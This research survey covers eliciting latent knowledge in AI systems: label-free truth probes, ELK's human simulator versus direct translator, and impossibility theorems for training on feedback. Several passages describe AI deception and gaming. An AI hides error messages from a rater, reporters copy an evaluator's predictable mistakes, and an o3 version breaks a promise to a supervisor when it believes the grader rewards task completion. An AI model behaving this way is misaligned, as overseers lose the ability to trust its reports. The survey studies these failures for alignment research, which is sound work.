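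The activations may add more when a model deliberately withholds an answer. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (Dingeto, 2026) adapts a forensic method that shows a suspect the true detail of a crime among plausible decoys and looks for a stronger response to it. The adapted test uses a model's activations to identify which of several candidate answers the model recognises as correct. Across eight models, it reached 0.70 to 0.87 balanced accuracy, where chance is 0.25. The score stayed high when a model hid an answer it knew, and fell to the level of unknown questions after training had removed the knowledge. The test therefore separates what a model knows from what it says, but not what it thinks is correct from what it expects people to think is correct, since those would usually be the same candidate.

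### Following Alice

Farquhar and colleagues proved that a label-free search can return almost any feature, and they ran experiments to test which one it does return. They applied several methods to film reviews, using Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model. The prompt introduced Alice as an expert whom everyone agrees with and copies, then asked for the sentiment of a review. After the review, it stated Alice's opinion, "positive" or "negative", which the experimenters had chosen at random.

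Without Alice's opinion in the text, the methods classified the reviews by sentiment well. With it, CCS and two simpler clustering methods predicted her opinion accurately but failed to predict the sentiment. The activations still contained the sentiment, as smaller groups within the two large groups for Alice's opinion, and a probe trained with labels could detect it. For a model fine-tuned to follow instructions, it took several emphatic repetitions of Alice's view to get an equally clear result.

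Farquhar and colleagues caution that the probe may not have been tracking Alice's opinion. Each text contained her verdict and then a candidate answer, so a probe could get the same result by detecting only whether the two words matched.

Another of their experiments avoids this problem because Alice never gives an opinion on the text being classified. In the prompt's worked examples, Alice identified each text's topic correctly unless it was a company. She always got those wrong, which the prompt attributed to her dislike of capitalism. On new texts about companies, almost half of the CCS probes, which differed only in their random starting weights, gave the wrong answer Alice would have given, while still doing well on other topics. The simpler methods mostly still gave the correct topic.

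This is better evidence that a search can find a simulated person's answers. But Alice gives wrong answers about companies on purpose, so the probes were predicting what she would say, not what she believes. The probes may also have picked up the pattern in the worked examples without the model representing Alice as a person.

The prompt can affect the results even when nobody plants an opinion in it. On TruthfulQA, the label-free methods did better with Chinchilla when the prompt included an instruction to interpret questions literally and avoid common myths. This instruction should have made little difference if the methods had been reading a stable feature for the model's own knowledge. In the other models, the prompt's effect was less systematic.

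### Stress tests with competing features

Canavan and colleagues tested more methods on more realistic data. They studied unsupervised elicitation and easy-to-hard generalisation, which trains on easy questions with known answers in the hope that the result carries over to harder ones. They argue that the usual benchmarks make both approaches look better than they are, because the benchmarks have no feature more prominent than truth, equal numbers of true and false examples, and only questions that have an answer. They built datasets that lack each of these properties.

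The models were pre-trained Llama 3.1 models without further training, mostly the 8-billion-parameter one. Some methods used prompts. One, bootstrapping, starts with the model's own answers, puts them into the prompt as worked examples, and repeats. Others used linear probes: CCS, the direction of greatest variation, and an easy-to-hard probe trained on statements about which of two numbers is larger. For comparison, the researchers also gave some methods the correct labels, to see how much less accurate the methods were without labels.

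To test sycophancy, Canavan and colleagues paired a correct and an incorrect solution to each of a set of school maths problems. They then added a remark that a professor had given a certain answer, which matched one of the two solutions at random. Most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. Superficial changes to one solution had less effect. Extra punctuation usually lowered accuracy by under 5 points, and a change of tense usually lowered it by under 2. Canavan and colleagues suggest that the professor's view is more salient to the model, and so easier for a search to find.

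As with Alice, this may not show human belief displacing the model's own knowledge. Professors are usually right about school maths, so a sensible reader would give the remark some weight. A probe that follows the professor may partly be measuring the model's own credence, which the remark has shifted.

The result on political statements is harder to explain away. The statements came from a fact-checking website and were labeled for factual correctness and political leaning, which were uncorrelated. When the prompt asked whether a statement was left-wing, every method's answers matched leaning better than correctness, as they should. When it asked whether the statement was factually correct, nearly all still matched leaning better. The only exceptions were ensembles built from many directions of variation. When the prompt asked whether online comments were sexually explicit, most methods'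 answers matched toxicity at least as well as sexual explicitness.

Unbalanced training data had mixed effects. CCS got worse on maths when all the training solutions were correct, as expected given how it subtracts averages. Surprisingly, it did as well as usual, or better, when all the solutions were incorrect. The researchers also tested whether the methods could detect malicious sequences of computer commands after training on data that was at least 99% safe. Only the easy-to-hard probe, which doesn't use that data, got above an AUC of 0.75. It reached 0.87 with the 70-billion-parameter model but 0.67 with the smaller one.

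For questions without an answer, they mixed maths solutions with political value judgements, such as claims about how the law should treat the right to bear arms. A good method would give extreme scores to the maths and middling scores to the politics. They measured this by

$$\text{relative confidence} = \frac{\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{Var}(G)}{\mathrm{Var}(X)},$$

where $G$ is the set of scores on maths and $X$ is an equal mixture of both kinds. It is 50% if the two kinds of question get the same spread of scores, and approaches 100% if the political scores cluster in the middle. Every method that worked without labels for the task stayed below 60%, including some that ranked the maths solutions well. This matters for separating the model's own knowledge from human belief, because plans to test methods on questions nobody can answer require that a method's confidence means something.

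The researchers tried two ways to improve the results. The first was to combine up to 256 probes in an ensemble, in case a less prominent one tracked the truth. They weighted the probes either by agreement with the others or by performance on the easy questions. The second was to train a single probe on both the CCS loss and the easy labels, so that the labels would rule out irrelevant features. Both sometimes helped, as the ensembles did on the political statements, but neither worked reliably. A published method for removing distracting features by normalising clusters of examples separately didn't noticeably help with the professor's remark either.

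Canavan and colleagues didn't test methods that fine-tune the model, or richer consistency constraints than those in CCS. They also concede that mixing maths with political claims is artificial, and that some methods learned only to tell the two kinds of text apart. Their main worry is that in practice, without an answer key, nobody would notice a failure such as a truth probe sorting statements by political leaning.

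### A success on common misconceptions

A method that fine-tunes did much better on misconceptions. It is the one that failed to discover the made-up rule about poems that mention the sun. Wen, Ankner and colleagues, in *Unsupervised Elicitation*, call it internal coherence maximisation. Its logical rules are simple, such as never marking two different answers to one question as correct. It measures how well the model can predict the labels from one another by

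$$\mathcal{P}_\theta(D) = \sum_i \log P_\theta\big(y_i \mid x_i,\, D \setminus (x_i, y_i)\big).$$

For each question $x_i$, the score uses the probability that the model gives to the label $y_i$ after seeing all the other labelled questions in the dataset $D$. Checking every possible set of labels would take too long, so the method labels examples one at a time and keeps or rejects each new label depending on how it changes the overall score. The researchers then fine-tune the model on the resulting labels.

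With Llama 3 models, this method matched fine-tuning on the benchmarks' own labels for TruthfulQA, for checking maths solutions and for judging which of two responses is more helpful. It also beat training on labels from crowd workers. TruthfulQA answers can be labelled coherently in at least two ways, by what is true and by what is popular, and the method's labels were close to the truth. This is evidence against the simplest version of the worry, that a label-free method will always return what most people think.

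The method might still have failed on the political statements. Canavan and colleagues tested bootstrapping as a substitute that needs fewer resources and produces labels of similar accuracy, and it tracked political leaning on those statements. The results may differ because TruthfulQA has no competing feature as prominent as politics.

TruthfulQA also can't show whether the method found the model's own knowledge or its prediction of what experts believe. Experts already knew the answers, and refutations of common myths are all over the internet, so a model can predict what a well-informed person would say. A feature that represents expert opinion would be coherent, reject popular misconceptions and match the answer key as well as the model's own knowledge would.

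## The same problem in ELK: the human simulator and the direct translator

Researchers had already encountered the problem of distinguishing a model's own knowledge from human belief before the 2022 paper on CCS, while working out how to train models with labels. Suppose developers train a model to answer questions, using only questions that people can answer reliably. On harder questions, the model might answer from its own knowledge or give the answer a person would give.

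### Honest answers and predicted answers

Paul Christiano of the Alignment Research Center (ARC), an AI safety research group, described the problem in *Teaching ML to answer questions honestly instead of predicting human answers* (2021). His example is a model that watches a few days of video and answers questions about what happens next, such as whether Alice will take the train home tonight. The model he wants, which he calls the intended model, combines a model of the world with a translation between that model and ordinary language. If it predicts that somebody will blackmail Alice tomorrow, it says so when asked. The alternative, the instrumental model, predicts which answer the people who produce the training data would give. If the blackmailer would fool those people, the instrumental model's answers leave out the blackmail, even though it also predicted the blackmail.

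Christiano gives two reasons why training might produce the instrumental model. First, people make mistakes, and only the instrumental model reproduces them. Second, the instrumental model may be simpler. A good model of the world already covers how people behave, so the instrumental model only has to point to the part that covers what people put into the training set. The intended model needs rules for putting everything it represents into words.

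He illustrates this with a made-up example in which the model of the world takes $N$ = one trillion bits to describe, the translation rules take 10,000 bits and the pointer takes 1,000. A training process biased towards short descriptions then favours the instrumental model by 9,000 bits, a tiny fraction of the total.

His proposed remedy was to train one network with two outputs, one for honest answers and one for predicted human answers. Training would settle both outputs and half of the model of the world first, and fill in the rest, including how people behave, on the condition that the two outputs agree on a set of carefully checked questions. Very few ways of modelling people would have them using language correctly, so this condition narrows the options a lot. By Christiano's estimate it saves as many bits as the translation costs, giving a total of

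$$\left(\tfrac{N}{2} + 11{,}000\right) + \left(\tfrac{N}{2} - 10{,}000\right) = N + 1{,}000,$$

the same as for the instrumental model. This only produces a tie. To break it, he proposed adding questions on which a more careful labelling process corrects the mistakes of an ordinary labeller. Evan Hubinger, who worked on the idea with him, described numerous problems with it, and ways to patch some of them, in *Answering questions honestly instead of predicting human answers* (2021).

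In *A naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization* (2021), Christiano reported that a large share of the machine learning researchers who are optimistic about alignment expect to find a way to get capable models to report their beliefs honestly on questions beyond the training data. They hope that honest answering is natural to learn. If a model buys a stock because it expects a merger, it already represents the merger, and mentioning it may take little extra machinery. Christiano was concerned that predicting people is also natural to learn.

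### The SmartVault

In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) turned this concern into a concrete problem. They imagine a diamond in the SmartVault, a building full of sensors and machinery that an AI system operates. Part of the system, the predictor, takes the camera footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. The system searches through many sequences and carries out one whose predicted footage looks good to people.

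Some of these sequences are too complicated for anyone to follow. One of them might replace the diamond with a fake, or tamper with the camera so it keeps showing a diamond. The predicted footage would look perfect, so the search might choose that sequence.

But the predictor has to represent the tampering in some way to predict this footage correctly, because the tampering is why the camera will still show a diamond. Christiano and colleagues therefore add a reporter, a second output that shares the predictor's internal computations and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still in the vault?" The obvious way to train the reporter is to have a weak AI operate the vault, so that people can understand everything that happens and label the answers. The developers then hope that the reporter also answers correctly when a stronger AI operates the vault.

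### Two reporters

Whether that hope comes true depends on what the reporter learns to do with the predictor's computations. To analyse this, Christiano and colleagues assume that the predictor and the person both reason with Bayes nets. A Bayes net is a set of variables connected by arrows, where an arrow from one variable to another means that the second depends on the first. For each variable, the net specifies how likely its values are given the variables that point to it, which are called its parents. Multiplying these gives the probability of any complete state of affairs:

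$$P(x_1, \dots, x_n) = \prod_i P\big(x_i \mid \text{parents}(x_i)\big).$$

Inference in a Bayes net means fixing the variables one has observed and computing the probabilities of the others.

The two nets can have different variables. A person's net might have one variable for the diamond's location, with values such as "in the vault" and "in a robber's bag". The predictor's net might have a variable for every point in space, recording what is there. The direct translator converts the predictor's variables into the person's. It finds the point where the diamond is and checks whether that point is inside the vault. The human simulator takes only the footage and the actions from the predictor, then does inference in the person's net to work out what somebody who saw them would believe.

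The human simulator and the direct translator can give very different answers, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose that a person gives theft a probability of 0.2 and camera tampering a probability of 0.01, and treats them as independent. The person expects the footage to show the diamond unless there is a theft without tampering, so the probability of seeing it is $0.8 + 0.2 \times 0.01 = 0.802$. After seeing it, the person gives the diamond a probability of $0.8 / 0.802$, or about 0.998, of being safe. The predictor, however, predicts that the planned actions will freeze the camera's picture and gives theft a probability of 0.95. The direct translator therefore reports a 0.05 probability that the diamond is safe, while the human simulator reports 0.998.

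Christiano had already written the two procedures as formulas in *Answering questions honestly given world model mismatches* (2021). Let $s$ be a history of events in the person's terms, $O(s)$ the footage that it would produce, and $P$ the person's probabilities. The same symbols with a prime refer to the AI's model of the world. For a question $q$ and footage $\omega$,

$$\text{HumanAnswer}(q, \omega) = \text{Answer}\big(q,\; P(s \mid O(s) = \omega)\big),$$

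$$\text{IntendedAnswer}(q, \omega) = \text{Answer}\big(q,\; c\,(P'(s' \mid O'(s') = \omega))\big).$$

Here $\text{Answer}$ turns beliefs about what happened into a reply, and $c$ translates the AI's histories into the person's. Christiano compares a history in which there is a cat in the room with one in which a hacked camera shows a cat. The translation $c$ maps these to different histories, although a person who sees only the footage would believe in both cases that there is a cat in the room.

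HumanAnswer doesn't use $c$ at all, so predicting the person can be simpler than translating if the translation is long and complicated. This is true even if the model has no other use for predictions about people. The problem is therefore broader than in his earlier post, where the instrumental model had an advantage because the network already had to predict people.

### What the labels reward

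The table shows how the two reporters answer "Is the diamond still in the vault?" in four scenes.

| Scene | Truth | Person's label | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The locks hold | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A robber takes the diamond on camera | No | No | No | No |
| A robber leaves a fake that fools the labeller | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| The AI arranges a swap that nobody could detect | No | No label | No | Yes |

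If the training data contains only scenes like the top two, both reporters match every label and have the same loss. Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* explains that training on a mistake-free list of answers gives the AI no reason to prefer the truth over what the questioner thinks is true. Which reporter the AI learns depends on the inductive biases of training.

Scenes like the third break the tie in favour of the human simulator, because the direct translator incurs a loss for answering correctly. Only predictable labelling errors have this effect. If a labeller sometimes presses the wrong button at random, neither reporter can anticipate it, and the loss rises equally for both. But people who miss well-made fakes will do so consistently, and a human simulator can learn to predict that.

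A single predictable error is enough in principle to give the human simulator a lower loss, but how many errors are tolerable in practice depends on how strongly training otherwise favours the direct translator. Christiano and colleagues reason that if 10,000 examples were enough to learn the direct translator, an error rate well below one in 10,000 would be acceptable. They suggest reducing errors by, for example, penalising only answers that people are confident are wrong, training an AI critic to point out how a labeller might have been fooled, and rechecking the few examples that most influence the reporter. They expect these methods to reduce errors substantially, so they treat the tie as the more fundamental obstacle. Eliezer Yudkowsky, another alignment researcher, had put more weight on the errors.

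### Better data and better simulators

Developers need labelled scenes that the human simulator gets wrong, so that training favours the direct translator. Christiano and colleagues test proposals through a game in which a builder proposes a training method and a breaker describes a situation where it would produce a bad reporter. The situation only has to be possible, not likely, because the researchers want a method that works however the predictor reasons.

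One proposal is to have a trusted person operate the vault, try to fool other people who are watching, and then label what really happened. Suppose the camera's software has a hundred weaknesses that a person could find. The operator thinks of numbers 7, 9 and 42, and exploits number 9. An observer thinks of numbers 12, 17 and 90, sees no sign of them, and concludes that nobody tampered with the camera. A reporter that simulates the observer now gives the wrong answer, while the direct translator gives the right one.

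The breaker replies with a better simulator. The operator's plan still makes sense in human concepts, so a reporter could do the best inference possible in those concepts, which amounts to checking for all hundred weaknesses. It would miss the trick only if the predictor had missed it too, since predicting the altered footage correctly requires recognising the trick. In that case the direct translator would also be wrong, so the two reporters again have the same training loss. Their answers differ once a superhuman AI finds an attack that human concepts don't cover, such as corrupting the camera's memory through a property of transistors that no human understands.

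The builder can try to extend the human concepts. People learn by doing science, and AI assistants might speed this up enough for people to understand as much as the predictor does. Christiano and colleagues grant that such assistants can be trained to help honestly, for instance by debating one another or by breaking hard questions into parts that people can check. With this help, an operator could produce and label tricks that no unaided person would understand, and a simulator limited to the original human concepts would fail on them.

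The breaker answers that science may be too slow. A predictor learns by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts a network's internal numbers to reduce its loss, and learning the same things through explanations and experiments may take more compute. Christiano and colleagues compare a future version of AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, with a system that can explain why a protein folds as it does. The second could take far more compute to train. The difference matters because they want a solution that adds only a little to the compute needed to train the AI, since developers might otherwise skip it. If science is too slow, the simulator can use the best human-understandable concepts that the available compute allows, and it will match every label that people and their assistants can produce.

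The last proposal, which Christiano and colleagues call imitative generalisation, uses gradient descent to improve the human concepts directly. It searches for the change to a person's Bayes net that would let them make the best predictions with AI assistance, and it penalises changes they find implausible. If this worked, people could use whatever the predictor had learned to label scenes.

It may fail because of ontology mismatch. An ontology here is the set of things a model of the world has variables for, and the net that predicts best may have no variables for diamonds or robbers. A person who adopted that net's ontology could predict the footage in detail but would be no closer to labelling whether the diamond is in the vault. They would need to know how the new variables relate to the old concepts, which is the translation problem the reporter was supposed to solve.

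Christiano and colleagues work through a small example in the Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die by fixed rules. The predictor tracks every cell. People in this world see only counts of live cells, and they think in terms of objects, such as one of size five that moves diagonally. A direct translator needs a description of exactly which pattern of cells makes up each object. That description grows in proportion to the size of the pattern, while a description of how the objects behave grows more slowly. If the patterns are large enough, the human simulator is simpler than the direct translator, even though the predictor represents everything perfectly.

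Ontology mismatch doesn't make translation impossible either. Christiano and colleagues imagine aliens giving us the program that runs our universe. By watching it run, we might work out within a few years which parts correspond to familiar objects, much sooner than we could have written the program, and the right match might be obvious once found. But they want a procedure for recognising the right match in any such program, and they don't have one. They conclude that better data isn't enough in the worst case, and turn to regularisers, which penalise a reporter for how it computes its answers. ARC also received proposals to add sensors or run new experiments. *Counterexamples to some ELK proposals*, also from ARC, gives one or two cases against each approach it considers.

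The reply to the operator proposal is the hardest to avoid, because it requires only a reporter that reasons well in human concepts. The later replies depend on how far an AI's concepts differ from ours, which is unknown. Christiano and colleagues think it unlikely that an AI would see only atoms where people see objects. They worry more about differences that nobody could describe neatly. In simple settings, the human simulator may not be a problem. ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (2022) proposes small test problems, such as a grid with two cameras and a diamond on a pressure plate, where little favours the human simulator and ordinary training should be enough.

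### A probe is a simple reporter

A probe also takes a model's internal computations and outputs an answer to a question, so it is a simple kind of reporter. The other terms correspond too:

| In ELK | In label-free search |
|---|---|
| Predictor | Language model |
| The predictor's internal variables | Activations |
| Reporter | Probe |
| Direct translator | Probe that reads the model's own credence, $m(q)$ |
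| Human simulator | Probe that reads the human-belief feature, $h(q)$ |
| Labels on questions people can answer | Consistency constraint |

Some researchers have treated the two as one project. EleutherAI's *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, which aims to get language models to reveal what they know, builds on the work of Burns and colleagues. Christiano and colleagues also discuss reading the answer directly from the predictor. If a single neuron represented whether the diamond is in the vault, one could look at that neuron. But the neuron one finds might instead represent whether a person thinks the diamond is there. They suggest that the neuron's connections to other neurons might show which of the two it represents.

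Dropping the labels removes one of the human simulator's two advantages. If a labeller wrongly believes that polygraphs accurately detect lies and labels that claim true, training on the label penalises a probe that reads the model's own credence and rewards one that reads human belief. CCS doesn't use labels, so it can't reward a probe for copying the mistake. Training without labels may also be practical on a large scale. Wen and colleagues trained a chat assistant from the pre-trained version of Anthropic's Haiku 3.5 without human supervision, and it outperformed one they trained similarly with human supervision.

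But removing the labels doesn't remove the human-belief feature from the model. The search is then in roughly the same position as a reporter trained on error-free labels, where both candidates fit and something else decides between them. For CCS, the deciding factor can be how confident each feature is, which may still favour human belief. An ELK trainer who discarded every doubtful label would be in much the same position, so the benefit of dropping labels depends on how many predictable errors they contained.

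The correspondence is not exact, partly because ELK trains a reporter that can do its own reasoning, while a linear probe only computes a weighted sum of the model's activations. The probe cannot work out what a person would conclude from a video, so it can return that person's beliefs only if the model has already computed them.

In the ELK report, Christiano and colleagues considered the possibility that a reporter reuses the predictor's existing model of people. They set it aside because they thought preventing the reuse wouldn't help, since the reporter could still learn to simulate people by itself. With a linear probe, however, reuse is the only danger, and it is a serious one for language models because they learn by predicting what people write.

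The probe's simplicity limits the direct translator as well. If the model's concepts differ so much from ours that translating them takes a complicated function, no direction in the activations represents the model's own credence in a human sentence. There may still be a direction for human belief, because what people would say about the sentence is already in human terms. A linear search could then find only human belief, and extra constraints on the same probe wouldn't help. Fine-tuning the whole model, as Wen and colleagues do, could teach it a more complicated translation, but could also teach it to simulate people.

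The two lines of research also have different standards of success. For ELK, one plausible counterexample defeats a method, even if no existing model works that way. Christiano estimated perhaps a 50% chance that a solution of this kind is possible. Label-free search is meant to work on the networks that developers train, where truth may happen to have a simple representation, so a counterexample in the Game of Life doesn't refute it. Good results on today's models don't satisfy the ELK standard, because a method could stop working once models develop concepts that people lack.

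ELK also tries to answer a narrower set of questions. A reporter's answer counts as a failure only if it is clearly wrong about something concrete, such as whether the diamond is in the vault, and the model understands the question and knows that the answer is wrong. Christiano and colleagues rely on cases where nobody would dispute that the model knows the answer, rather than formally defining knowledge. Label-free search can't be so selective because it applies one probe to every question in a dataset, including questions on which the model may have no definite belief.

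### Reporters that simulate nobody

*Clarifying what ELK is trying to achieve* (2022) argues that the bad reporter fails because it reasons for itself instead of looking up what the predictor knows. On this view, literally simulating a person is only one example of the failure, and the name "human simulator" is misleading because it suggests that the reporter is trying to please people.

The post supports this with a simpler case that has no predictor. Suppose developers train an AI on questions that people can answer, with perfect labels. It will probably learn to work out the answers without predicting what a person would think, since that would be an unnecessary step. But it still can't answer questions far harder than any in its training, because its training didn't teach it how. A reporter that ignores the predictor has the same limitation, even if it aims only to answer correctly. Many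 such reporters could fit the training data, and they needn't reason the way people do.

The ELK report partly anticipates this objection. It keeps the name "human simulator" for an improved version that uses the best concepts people could be taught and doesn't copy any real person's reasoning. ARC's *ELK prize results* describes a later counterexample that is even less like a person. This reporter uses the predictor's internal state as a source of random numbers to pick one of the possible worlds that fit the footage. Its answers vary with the predictor's state, as a direct translator's would, but they don't depend on what that state means.

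The objection means that a label-free search could rule out ordinary human belief and still not isolate the model's own knowledge. Expert opinion would remain a candidate, and so might a feature for what follows from the evidence an article presents. Both would pass a test built around known human errors.

The objection's claim that the failure comes from a lack of ability fits language models less well. A probe that reads the human-belief feature does look inside the predictor, and the correct answer may be in the same activations. The main obstacle for a linear probe on a model trained to predict human text is that the model may encode what people think in a form that is easier to translate than the truth. The post mentions this possibility but leaves it aside as a separate obstacle.

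## What has been proved about training on feedback

The ELK report used examples to show that a bad reporter can fit the training data as well as a good one. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) proves formal versions of this argument for AI systems trained on verdicts about their answers. The theorems show that such training can't guarantee honesty, but they don't rule out that it sometimes produces it, so the title overstates the result.

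### What developers can reward

Friedl and colleagues use a causal influence diagram to describe training. This is a Bayes net whose arrows stand for causes, with an added decision, which the agent makes, and an added utility, which scores the result. An agent here is a system that observes something and then chooses an answer.

Suppose an AI weather reporter answers questions about rain from satellite readings. Its developers all live in one city, and they can ask it about rain there or in a remote valley.

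| Variable | Does the agent observe it before answering? | Do the developers observe it? |
|---|---|---|
| The question | Yes | Yes |
| Satellite readings | Yes | No |
| Rain in the city | No | Yes |
| Rain in the valley | No | No |

In the diagram, arrows run from the rain in both places to the satellite readings, and from the readings and the question to the answer. Variables the developers see are observable, and the rest are latent.

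When the question is about the city, the developers can look out of the window and score the answer 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. They can't do this for the valley, because they need the correct answer to calculate the utility and they don't have it. They could phone a farmer who lives there, but then the utility would depend on what the farmer says, which may be wrong.

A training strategy is a utility function whose inputs are all observable, plus a procedure for gathering examples and adjusting the agent. It solves eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) if it produces a capable agent that answers honestly, including about latent variables.

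### When honest answers are true

The definitions use two versions of the diagram, one for how the world works and one for how the agent thinks it works. An answer about a variable $Y$ is truthful if it is the actual value of $Y$. It is honest if it is the most probable value under the agent's own model $\mathcal{M}^A$, given everything the agent observes, $o$. That is, the answer $y$ is honest if

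$$\Pr_{\mathcal{M}^A}(Y = y \mid o) \;\geq\; \Pr_{\mathcal{M}^A}(Y = \hat{y} \mid o) \quad \text{for every possible value } \hat{y}.$$

An honest answer to a yes-or-no question is yes when the model's own credence $m(q)$ is above one half, so credences of 0.51 and 0.99 give the same answer.

Friedl and colleagues use football referees to show how an honest answer can be false. One referee lacks information, relies on linesmen who are right 99% of the time, and repeats one of their rare mistakes. Another has a bad model of the world, wrongly believing that the linesmen have taken bribes, and overrules a correct call.

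Theorem 4.1 covers agents with neither problem. If an agent's observations determine the value of $Y$, and the agent is capable enough, its honest answers about $Y$ are exactly the truthful ones. The proof shows that the condition on observations amounts to certainty, so linesmen who are right 99% of the time don't meet it. Neither does most evidence about the future or about open scientific questions.

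The condition on capability comes from Richens and Everitt (2024), who proved in *Robust agents learn causal world models* that an agent that does well under a large enough range of changes to its environment must have learned an approximate causal model of it. For example, suppose an agent has to say whether it will rain, and the chance of rain is 0.2, so the agent says no. Then somebody forces rain with probability $p$ and otherwise leaves the weather alone, and the agent knows this. The chance of rain becomes $p + 0.2(1 - p)$, which reaches one half at $p = 0.375$. An agent that switches its answer at that point behaves as if it knew that the original chance was 0.2. Richens and Everitt reconstruct the whole causal model from such switching points.

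The result requires good performance under every mixture of such changes, which no one could check in a real training run. It also assumes that the agent's decision doesn't alter the environment. That is reasonable for a weather reporter but less so for an AI whose answers determine what people do next.

When developers can check the truth, rewarding true answers also rewards honest answers, even if the agent's evidence is incomplete, because its best guess is the answer most likely to earn the reward. Economists have long used scoring rules that reward forecasters for reporting their real credences. But using these rules requires knowing the actual outcome, and they work only while the forecaster is trying to score well. ELK requires the agent to stay honest on questions that nobody will ever score.

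### When the evaluator makes mistakes

To cover those questions, Friedl and colleagues add an evaluator, which sees part of the situation and gives a verdict. The agent gets a utility of 1 if its answer matches the verdict and 0 otherwise. An evaluation simulator is an agent whose answers are the evaluator's best guesses. It is like the human simulator, except that the evaluator could also be a program or another AI.

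An agent is robustly capable on a set of situations if its answers earn the highest possible expected utility in each one. According to Theorem 5.1, if the evaluator makes learnable mistakes during training, every robustly capable agent is dishonest and an evaluation simulator.

A mistake is learnable if, given what the agent observes, the evaluator's most probable verdict differs from the most probable truth. Suppose an engineer checks code, some of which contains a flaw the agent can recognise, and the agent gets a reward of 1 for matching the engineer's verdict and 0 otherwise. If the engineer misses this flaw 40% of the time, in no pattern the agent can detect, "incorrect" is still the most likely verdict. The agent's average reward is 0.6 for answering honestly and 0.4 for calling the code correct. If the engineer misses the flaw 60% of the time, calling the code correct gets the higher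 average reward. This can happen even when the engineer's overall error rate is low. An engineer who misses only 5% of flaws may miss nearly all of one kind, and an agent that recognises this kind can learn to call such code correct.

Friedl and colleagues also use checking code as their example. In it, developers have code that an engineer has labelled, and they hope the agent will also judge code whose flaws are too subtle for the engineer to notice.

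| Code | Truth | Engineer's verdict | Honest agent | Evaluation simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Works on every input | Correct | Correct | Correct | Correct |
| Crashes as soon as it runs | Incorrect | Incorrect | Incorrect | Incorrect |
| Fails on one rare input, which the engineer misses | Incorrect | Correct | Incorrect | Correct |

If the training data includes code like the bottom row, the honest agent loses utility there and Theorem 5.1 applies.

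The theorem guarantees less than its wording suggests. A robustly capable agent has to match the verdicts in training, but the proof doesn't determine its answers anywhere else. An agent could copy the engineer on the one kind of flaw that appeared in training and be honest about all others. Real training also stops well short of the best possible score. In *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) cite earlier experiments in which a strong model trained on a weaker model's labels avoided some, but not all, of the weaker model's errors. They suggest that training tends to find simple rules, and that being right can be simpler than reproducing every mistake. By the same reasoning, a mistake with a simple pattern, such as agreeing with the user, is likely to survive.

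If the mistakes are predictable, the developers might try to correct for them. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies this for people who rate an AI's actions after seeing only part of what happened. In one example, an AI installs software and can hide error messages from the log that the rater reads. If the rater isn't suspicious enough of a clean log, ordinary training rewards hiding the errors. If the developers know exactly what the rater believes after seeing each log, the ratings in some cases contain enough information to recover what the rater wants. In the installation example they don't, because a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the AI was set to hide errors, so the ratings reveal only an average value for the two cases. In three of four small simulations, correcting for the rater's limited view led to the best behaviour,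 though the researchers attributed one of those three results to luck.

### When the feedback is perfect

Theorem 5.2 covers the case where the evaluator is always right during training but would be wrong in some situation outside it. If the training strategy is also indifferent between robustly capable agents, it may produce the evaluation simulator instead of an honest agent.

The proof compares two possible goals for an agent. One gives it a utility of 1 for naming the most probable value of $Y$, and the other gives it a utility of 1 for matching the evaluator. As long as the evaluator is right, the same answers are best for both goals. In the code example, an agent with either goal gets a perfect score when trained on only the top two rows, but the two agents answer differently on the code in the bottom row. Adding any number of examples like those in the top two rows doesn't distinguish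 them.

Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, proved a related limit by keeping the agent's goal fixed and varying its model of the world. In their example, a medical AI knows exactly how often each of two treatments works. Two causal models fit everything anyone has observed but disagree about patients whose blood pressure is fixed by another drug. Under one model, the first treatment works 20% of the time for these patients and the second works 80% of the time. Under the other, the figures are 80% and 40%. Nobody can tell from the AI's past behaviour which treatment it would choose for these patients.

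The same paper considers an AI whose real goal differs from the one its observers measure. If nothing is known about how the two goals are related, nothing can be inferred from its past behaviour about its choices in new situations. If the goals are known to agree often enough, past behaviour limits what those choices can be. For ELK, this suggests that developers who can't get certainty might still get a useful bound, provided they can justify an assumption about how closely the agent's goal tracks the truth.

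### What "may" leaves open

Theorem 5.2 relies heavily on its definition of "indifferent". A strategy is indifferent between two agents if, for all the developers know, it could produce either one. The proof shows that the evaluation simulator is among the best-scoring agents, and it follows almost immediately that an indifferent strategy may produce it. The theorem doesn't give a probability for this outcome, and it would hold even if training produced the simulator only once in a million runs.

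The abstract states the result more broadly, for every feedback-based strategy that depends only on the agent's behaviour. But such a strategy might have an inductive bias that reliably favours honest agents. If the developers knew this, the strategy wouldn't be indifferent, so the theorem wouldn't apply to it.

Inductive bias can also favour the evaluator. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a training run without safety training. They fine-tuned two copies of each version on invented documents. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task and company leaders who prefer honesty. The other copy's documents swapped the two preferences. Both copies then faced a coding task that they could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. A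 late version broke the promise 87% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards finishing, and 9% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%. The test measured actions, not answers about hidden facts, so it isn't direct evidence of an evaluation simulator, but it suggests that further training can make a model depend more on what it thinks the grader rewards.

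Developers might use this dependence by telling the model which evaluator to satisfy. Harris and colleagues trained a small model to judge users' answers to one-digit addition problems, with a reward that often favoured agreeing with wrong answers. Each prompt stated how easily the evaluator was swayed. After training, they described an evaluator that couldn't be swayed at all, which had not appeared in training. The model approved 21.6% of wrong answers, compared with 47.9% after the same training without the descriptions. The method failed in three of nine runs that differed only in their random seed. Those runs aren't a clean example of Theorem 5.2, since a model that always agrees would have scored badly on part of the training too. Even so, success depends on how the model generalizes from the evaluators in training to a better one, which the training rewards can't determine.

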